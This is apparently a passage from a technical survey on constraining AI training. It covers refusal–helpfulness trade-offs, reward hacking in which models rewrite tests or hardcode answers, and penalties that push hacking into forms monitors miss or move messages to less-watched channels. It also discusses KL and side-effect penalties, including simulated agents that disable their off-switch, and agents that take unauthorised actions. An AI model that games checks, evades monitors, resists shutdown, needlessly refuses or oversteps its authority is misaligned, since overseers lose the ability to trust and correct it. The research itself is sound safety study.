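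Comparisons between models give a less clear picture. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured needless refusals and harmful answers in 21 models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). A trade-off could still exist within each model. Better training data may reduce both errors in some models, while stricter training reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals in others, and these patterns can cancel out. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce one error without accepting a fixed amount of the other.

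The wording of the training answers seems to affect how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on ordinary refusal statements with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The models trained on reasons answered more of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some needless refusals may therefore come from learning to repeat a stock phrase whenever a prompt looks suspicious.

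### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed its training partly to avoid these problems. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, fully answered the neutral-sounding request and refused the more suspicious one. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, although the danger came from the details in the answer.

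Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores each answer for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, general guidance scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours general guidance. In the example with A, B and C, this would amount to adding an option that causes neither harm and earns more than C.

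Multiplying the two scores still lets helpfulness make up for a lower safety score, so it doesn't enforce a strict safety limit. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.8 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.7. Mixture of Judges prevents this by giving no reward to an answer that fails any check.

OpenAI trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. Yuan and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared o3 with GPT-5, but those models differ in many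 other ways.

Including only safe answers weakens the helpfulness comparison. If one version answers a difficult prompt unsafely, that answer drops out of its average, so the two averages may cover different prompts. The paired design is still better evidence than the correlation across 21 models, and it suggests that part of the lost helpfulness came from offering the model only two choices.

### Applying a safety measure everywhere

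A safety measure can also damage answers that were never harmful. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) tested this by varying the strength of contrastive decoding. This method lowers a word's score in proportion to the score that a deliberately unsafe model gives it, and it requires no retraining. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score of answers that needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost 0.

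About 88% of the answers were harmless from the start, so the method ruined most answers to remove harm from fewer than 6% of them. Hu and colleagues then applied it only when a separate model detected unsafe text, first deleting the last few words. At full strength, harmful answers fell to 4.6%, and answers beat those of GPT-4o in about half of comparisons, up from almost none. The targeted version improved both safety and quality, so the earlier loss of quality was not necessary for safety. A loss of quality alone is therefore poor evidence of a trade-off, though the experiment doesn't show how a policy would adapt to a constraint, because nothing was retrained.

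### Factual accuracy, detail and relevance

A language model can avoid false statements by making fewer statements. An answer with one correct fact is much easier to produce than an answer with fifty, but both are 100% accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for accuracy reduces detail. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each one.

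Their full reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $W$ is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance. Setting $\lambda$ or $\mu$ to zero removes a term, which shows what each one contributes. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. Win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

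| Terms in the reward | Accuracy | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy, detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

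Rewarding accuracy alone increased detail, from 23.5 to 30.0 supported claims, but it made the answers less relevant and lowered the win rate. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well raised the scores for both accuracy and detail but lowered the win rate further. This version had the lowest win rate of the five, yet an engineer who tracked only accuracy and detail would have chosen it.

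The accuracy term may have helped to preserve detail. Chen and colleagues added 1 to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also penalises very short answers. With no errors, an answer containing one correct claim scores 0.5 and an answer containing ten scores 0.91. The effect fades as answers get longer, so it can't explain the whole increase.

In an earlier stage of the same project, training the model to imitate the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each prompt did reduce detail. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The two stages had the same goal but opposite effects on detail, so whether raising accuracy reduces detail can depend on the training method.

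Adding relevance to the accuracy reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. This is strong evidence for measuring the neglected quality, because the two versions differ only in that term. But both the training reward and the final test relied on a language model's preference. Chen and colleagues used a different model for each, but no human judges. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines its accuracy reward with a score for general quality and a penalty for length.

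Rewarding detail can reduce accuracy too. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the small language model Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of historical figures. The reward depended on the number of facts, the share that were true and the quality of the writing. The model learned to add many facts even though this made the biographies less accurate. When a reward adds such scores together, a large gain in detail can outweigh a loss of correctness. A minimum threshold for correctness would limit how much accuracy the model could give up for detail.

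### Reducing one bias

Studies of bias can directly test whether correcting one fault affects similar ones. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them for bias on nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance.

The researchers used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In one question, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. Half of the questions give too little information, so the correct answer is a neutral one such as "Not answerable". The other half include enough to identify the person. Training used direct preference optimization on 3,847 gender questions.

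Overall accuracy, combining questions with enough information and questions with too little, rose for every attribute in all three models. The average improvement was 14.5% for Mistral 7B, 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On questions with too little information, however, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. It also fell for sexual orientation and disability status in Llama. These declines were not visible in the combined figures because accuracy rose so much on the questions with enough information.

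The result for physical appearance is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was significant at the 0.1% level in each model. The result for disability status is much weaker, as it was significant in only one model, and only at the 5% level. About thirty such tests would produce one or two results like this by chance.

A lower score on these questions also doesn't necessarily mean more prejudice. The correct answer is neutral, so a model loses accuracy whenever it names someone, whether or not its choice fits a stereotype. Half of the training questions had a definite answer, which may have made the models more likely to guess.

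Some of the improvement may have little to do with gender bias either. Mistral began to follow the required answer format more often, which would raise its accuracy on every attribute. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of learning about bias from that of learning the format. A comparison model trained on BBQ-style questions unrelated to social groups would help separate the two.

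Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods of reducing bias on ten language models in 160 experiments, each targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession. The methods changed the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its parameters, so none of them was a constraint during full training. The targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments. Scores became significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on other categories.

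The score combines bias with coherence:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above an unrelated one. SS is the percentage in which it ranks a stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. If an edit lowers SS from 60 to 55 but also lowers LMS from 90 to 75, the overall score falls from 72 to 67.5 even though the model has become less stereotyped.

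Many of the worse scores may therefore reflect less coherent models rather than more biased ones. Coherence fell on average in seven of the ten models. Since most interventions also failed to improve their target, the 31.5% figure mainly shows that the methods were crude. A separate plot of stereotype scores is better evidence for displacement, because many interventions in it reduced the targeted bias and increased others.

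Chand and colleagues also found improvements in other categories. Three of the largest came from editing the model's parameters, and coherence improved in two of those cases but fell by more than 20% in the third. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest declines, but its test contained only 78 examples, so a single changed answer moved its score by more than a percentage point.

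### Safety instructions in different languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) claims that a safety measure can increase the problem it targets, and calls this alignment backfire. Fukui simulated conversations within groups of ten language-model agents and varied how many of the agents were instructed to behave safely. A combined index of harmful group behaviour fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.77 in Japanese.

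The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The Japanese result had a p-value of 0.038. Fukui tested three families of models and found the English benefit in all of them, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. Another study covered 16 languages and found the expected benefit in eight. In the other eight, harm either increased or did not change, so not all of them count as reversals.

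The agents also received their safety measures as instructions in a prompt, without any training, so no policy learned to earn reward in another way. Fukui compares the results with the theory that drivers take more risks when they wear seat belts, but the experiment doesn't test whether constraints in training cause a similar effect. The results are still a good reason to test a safety measure in every language in which people will use it.

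### Penalties that also reduced cheating elsewhere

*Countdown-Code* provides some of the best evidence that suppressing one fault can reduce others. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built it to study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. The model must use arithmetic to combine a few numbers into a target number. It can edit both the solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. Training rewards a passing test, but the researchers can check exactly whether the model solved the original problem.

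Researchers first trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. This small share was enough to change the result of later reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, although it hadn't learned to cheat when it trained without those examples.

Khalifa and colleagues then reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The expected reward for an honest attempt is the probability that it succeeds. With $p$ at 0.25, cheating has the higher expected reward only on problems that the model solves less than 75% of the time, and with $p$ at 0.75, only on those it solves less than 25% of the time. A small penalty therefore discourages cheating only on problems that the model already solves well. As the model learns to solve more problems, an honest attempt becomes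 the better choice more often.

All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. The share of problems the model solved legitimately recovered and kept rising. The penalties therefore reduced cheating without teaching the model to avoid the task.

Cheating also fell on tasks that the penalty had never covered. The researchers tested the model on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. They measured the share of solutions passing the visible tests that cheated, for example by writing the expected answers directly into the program. Larger penalties led to less cheating on both sets. On HumanEval the rate dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, and on LeetCodeDataset it dropped from 0.14 to 0.03.

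This model mostly learned to rewrite tests when trained on the arithmetic problems, but on HumanEval it mainly copied expected answers. The penalty therefore reduced a kind of cheating that it didn't measure. This suggests that the two kinds share a cause, such as a general tendency to look for ways to pass without solving the problem.

The rate is the share of passing solutions that cheat, so it could also fall because the model found more honest solutions. This probably does not explain the whole drop from 0.38 to 0.15 on HumanEval. If the number of cheating solutions had stayed the same, honest ones would have had to rise to about three and a half times their original number. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

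The penalty limited the spread of cheating that training had introduced, but the cheating rate on HumanEval was still 0.15, about five times the 0.03 measured before any of this training. In the arithmetic task, removing the cheating examples before training worked even better. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems, more than any other version.

Telling the model in its prompt not to change the test file reduced cheating even faster than penalties did, but it hurt performance more. With a mild version of the instruction, the model solved only about 40% of problems, and with a stricter version it solved none. The fault, starting model and task were the same in each case, so the effect on performance depended on how the researchers suppressed the cheating.

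### Why the results differ

When training suppresses one fault, the model's new behaviour depends largely on what it can most easily do instead. In *Countdown-Code*, a model that gave up cheating could usually solve the problem. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, especially if it can't reliably tell the two apart. Safe-completion training reduced this problem by rewarding partial answers, which gave the model a useful alternative to both compliance and refusal.

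The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it covers every form of the fault. In *Countdown-Code*, every form of cheating requires changing a file in a way that a simple comparison with the original reveals, so the model couldn't escape the penalty by switching to another form of cheating within the task. By contrast, a model could satisfy the accuracy reward with correct but irrelevant facts. Most monitoring is less complete than a file comparison, and Wong and colleagues found that penalising detected reward hacking can move a model's behaviour towards forms that the monitor misses. Liu and Xia likewise found that monitoring one communication channel more closely than another can move messages to the less monitored one.

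Suppressing one fault often reduces others that share its cause. Training on gender questions improved accuracy on questions about other groups when the text contained the answer, perhaps because the models became better at using the text. The same training made them worse on questions about physical appearance when the text did not contain the answer. Suppressing one fault can therefore reduce another in one setting and worsen it in a different setting, even within the same model.

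These explanations come mostly from comparing studies with different models, tasks and methods. The accuracy experiments are an exception, because adding relevance to the reward changed its coverage and little else. Researchers could run a similar test for cheating in *Countdown-Code* by comparing a penalty for changing the test file with a penalty for changing either the test file or the target number. If incomplete coverage causes displacement, some models should change the target more often under the partial penalty and solve more problems under the full one.

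## Limiting total departure from a reference policy

Adding a cap for every harm works only for harms that someone has thought of and can measure. To guard against other harms, the designer can choose a reference policy whose behaviour people already accept and penalise any departure from it. This approach assumes that new harms mostly come from new behaviour.

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference picks option $i$ with probability $q_i$ and the trained policy picks it with probability $p_i$, the divergence is

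$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy more often picks options that the reference rarely picks. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the trained policy ever picks something that the reference never picks, the divergence is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, value KL for this property. They prove that optimising a policy under a limit on total variation distance, which measures only how much probability moves, raises the probability of only the reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

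### The best policy under the penalty

Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give this as the standard objective for training language models on human feedback. The example with urgent tasks already used the formula for the best policy. To derive it, define

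$$p^*_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j q_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}$$

Solving this for $r_i$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p^*_i}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the divergence from $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

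Suppose the reference in the example with options A, B and C picks A for 20% of tasks, B for 20% and C for 60%, which is also the best policy when both harms have a cap of 0.2. With $\beta$ at 2, training gives these policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 20% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Trained, no penalty on harm 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 8.9 |
| Trained, penalty of 3 on harm 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 7.8 |

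The penalty on harm 1 still doubles both B's share and harm 2, but the displacement is smaller than it would be without a reference. The penalty multiplies the weight of A by $e^{-3/2}$, or 0.22, and leaves the weights of B and C unchanged, so their ratio stays at about 2.5 to 1. B therefore gains 71% of the share that A loses and C gains 29%, whereas without the reference B would gain all of it.

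Raising $\beta$ weakens the displacement further. At $\beta = 10$, B takes only 33% of the freed share, but the reward falls to 6.7 even without the penalty on harm 1. B takes at least 25% of it however large $\beta$ is, because B's share of the tasks for which the reference doesn't use A is 25%.

### What a small divergence permits

KL divergence averages over everything a policy does, so a large change in how often it does something rare adds little to the total. If the reference policy causes a severe harm in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a policy only 0.1 nats away could cause it in 37 of every 1,000. In the table, the policy with no penalty on harm 1 is already 0.65 nats from its reference.

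Rare events matter even more if the reward model occasionally makes huge errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy.

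For example, suppose that errors give the reference's answers a score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and a policy raises this probability to $10/t$. The average score then rises by at least 10 for large $t$. The whole gain comes from errors, so the answers needn't be better. If $t$ is 1,000, the policy gives such answers 1% of the time instead of once in a million, and the divergence is 0.08 nats. If $t$ is 100,000, the divergence is about 0.001 nats. If the reference's probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats at either value of $t$.

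The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, overrated. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about that model, though a reward from another source, such as sales, could have heavier tails. The proof that light-tailed errors are harmless also assumes that errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true in practice.

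Ordinary reward models already cause trouble at moderate divergences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed more quality judgements than people could affordably supply, so they used a large reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and policies then optimised the smaller models' scores. As the divergence grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

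$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. Best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which gives a divergence from the reference of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of only 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the reference for the same improvement in the answers, partly because each step adds to the changes made by earlier ones.

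A divergence limit in nats therefore doesn't carry over from one training method to another. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and stay within a low limit.

The KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in their experiments. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model but no higher on the large one. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, leogao wrote that the team trusted this result less than the others because it was sensitive to training settings.

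The same rise and fall occurs in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

### When the reference is flawed

A KL penalty preserves the reference's faults as well as its strengths. Suppose the reference in the example picks A for 20% of tasks, B for 78% and C for 2%. With $\beta$ at 2, a penalty of 3 on harm 1 now sends more than 99% of the freed share to B. The first reference softened the displacement only because it already used the harmless option often. If a reference never uses C, the trained policy won't use it either, whatever the reward.

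A reference policy trained to imitate trustworthy people can still give some probability to actions those people never take, and this flaw is hard to see. Training makes the reference give a reasonable probability to the actions people do take, but it doesn't push the probability of all other actions to zero. If the reference gives a 1% probability to an action people never take, a policy that copies the reference will also take that action 1% of the time. Its divergence from the reference is then zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

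Cohen and colleagues argue that this gets worse in unfamiliar situations, where a careful imitator can't rule much out, and that training for reward will amplify whatever the imitator hasn't ruled out. They prove that, for an idealised imitator, after a simple event happens for the first time, a policy can earn almost the maximum reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. More training data doesn't directly change the bound on this divergence. It helps only by making simple new events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. No real system works like this imitator, so they also ran an experiment.

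In the experiment, a policy wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the language model Mixtral wrote the student's. The policy earned reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the teacher's total divergence from it over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) was limited to either 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the classifier rated as neutral, earning the policy half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the transcript contained a few silences, Mixtral also predicted more of them, and continuing the pattern added almost no divergence.

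GPT-3.5 judged the original Mixtral teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policies and 85% with the 10-nat ones. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, the divergence per token fell, but the 10-nat policies were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat policies were silent more often. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

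One proposed remedy is a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently credible model of the trusted people. If one credible model gives an action a probability of 2% and another gives it 0, the pessimistic reference gives it 0. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, any policy within a given divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of the trusted people's policy. But nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

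A reference policy's predictions can also be too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied references that predict an expert's movements as a bell curve. As the predicted spread shrank, the KL penalty and the training updates became very large, and returns fell or collapsed. For two bell curves of equal spread, the divergence is the squared distance between their averages divided by twice the variance. Averages 0.1 apart therefore give a divergence of 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 5 nats when it is 0.001. If the predicted spread is smaller than the real variation in good behaviour, the penalty can block even harmless improvements.

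The behaviour people trust also differs from the behaviour the reward model can judge. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) call an answer supported if each of its tokens was possible given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a more reliable one on 76% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and lets the policy choose freely among the rest. They report less overoptimisation than with a KL penalty. But a neural network gives nearly every token some probability, so in practice someone has to choose a probability cutoff for support.

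### Limits on the states a policy reaches

In a task with many steps, a policy can stay close to its reference in every state and still reach very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated diabetes patient. The training reward, or proxy, put too much weight on the price of insulin, and the trained policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference. Each dose looked normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum change in the true reward.

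Their alternative compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. In the small grid that Givchi and colleagues studied, constraining visits to cells likewise captured caution that constraining action frequencies had missed. Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\left(\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\nu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right)$$

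where $\nu$ is the trained policy's occupancy measure and $\nu_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. If a policy reaches a state and action 100 times as often as the reference does, each visit adds 99 to this sum, but only $\log 100$, or 4.6, to the corresponding KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence therefore discourages unfamiliar states much more strongly.

The guarantee depends on $r$, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Let $\Delta$ be the change in average reward from the reference to the trained policy, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. Then

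$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The square root is the most that errors in the proxy can add to its rise, so if the proxy rises by more than that, the true reward rises too. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward could fall by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation. A designer can use the bound without listing harms, but needs a value for $r$, which can only be estimated from examples with trustworthy ratings. The bound covers only the average true reward, so a rare and severe harm could still increase.

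Summing the divergence over every state of a large task is infeasible, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' states, and penalised states that it classified with high confidence as the trained policy's. They tested five tasks in which optimising the proxy does damage. In the traffic task, for instance, the proxy was average speed, which the policy raised by blocking motorway on-ramps. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

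| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

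Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. Penalising changes in occupancy had the clearest advantage in the glucose task, where it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions achieved none. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, perhaps because good policies there are far from the reference. In the chat task, an answer is a single step, so limits on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, and the small difference between their results could be chance.

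These figures use the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't see. But the occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights, so they should depend less on choosing the right one. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for language models as developers train them on long conversations and tool use.

### Penalising changes to the world

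Side-effect measures compare the state of the world with a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the system had done nothing, so they don't need a good reference policy. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a multiple of the difference from the reward. A robot then goes around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

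A simple way to measure the difference is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once a robot has broken one vase, it can never get back, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, the average loss of access to all possible states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(\rho(s', x) - \rho(s, x),\, 0\right)$$

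Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $\rho(s,x)$ measures how easily the system can get from $s$ to $x$, ranging from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). Each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty keeps growing.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) extends this from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the system a set of auxiliary goals and penalise changes in its ability to achieve them:

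$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the system could still earn on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. In small simulated grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because breaking or blocking something interferes with many goals at once. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the system does nothing useful. Finishing the task in these grids ended the episode, which reduced every $Q_i$ to zero and made the penalty exactly $\lambda$. The task earned a reward of 1, so a system with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished it.

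### The choice of baseline

Comparing the world with its starting state gives the system a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a system that made this comparison took the sushi off the belt.

A baseline in which the system has never acted avoids that problem but can make the system undo its own useful work. In another simulation, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of a belt, and the system earns a reward for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure at every later step. The system therefore rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

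Stepwise inaction, the baseline in the AUP formula, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The rescue therefore counts as a change only once, when it earns its reward, so the system gains nothing by reversing it. To count delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks a few steps after the system puts it on the belt, the system also has to predict what would happen after acting and after doing nothing. Turner and colleagues compared several versions on five small tasks, four of which appear here.

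| Penalty | Traps a crate | Disables the off-switch | Puts the vase back | Blocks a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | No | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, decreases only | No | Yes | No | No |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | No | No | No | No |

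AUP penalises increases in ability as well as decreases because a penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage a system from disabling its off-switch. A system that disables it can achieve more than one that people are about to shut down. Krakovna and colleagues object that penalising increases can also discourage improvements that people want. Contrary to the table, they also found that starting-state penalties kept systems from disabling the off-switch, possibly because they tuned the penalty's weight for each task.

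A stepwise inaction baseline fails where doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a winding road will crash unless the system steers, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but a designer would have to define one for each kind of task.

These measures also miss harms that leave the system's options unchanged, such as insulting a customer. Weighting states by how much people value them would help, but people would have to express those values, which is much of the work the approach was meant to avoid. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the early results as promising for some kinds of side effect, with important problems still open.

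There has been progress on setting the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scores and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which tune a setting to keep the rate of errors near a target. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but it covers only outcomes that someone has defined as undesirable and can detect.

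*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of tool-using language-model agents by testing finished systems rather than by changing their training. One such test, in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents took an unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others.

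A penalty on change would do little when a contact is ambiguous, because emailing the wrong person changes the world about as much as emailing the right one. The agent needs to ask which person the user means. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tried several ways of training small agents, but none of them got the agents to ask on new tasks with an ambiguous contact.

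## Choosing, enforcing and revising the set of constraints

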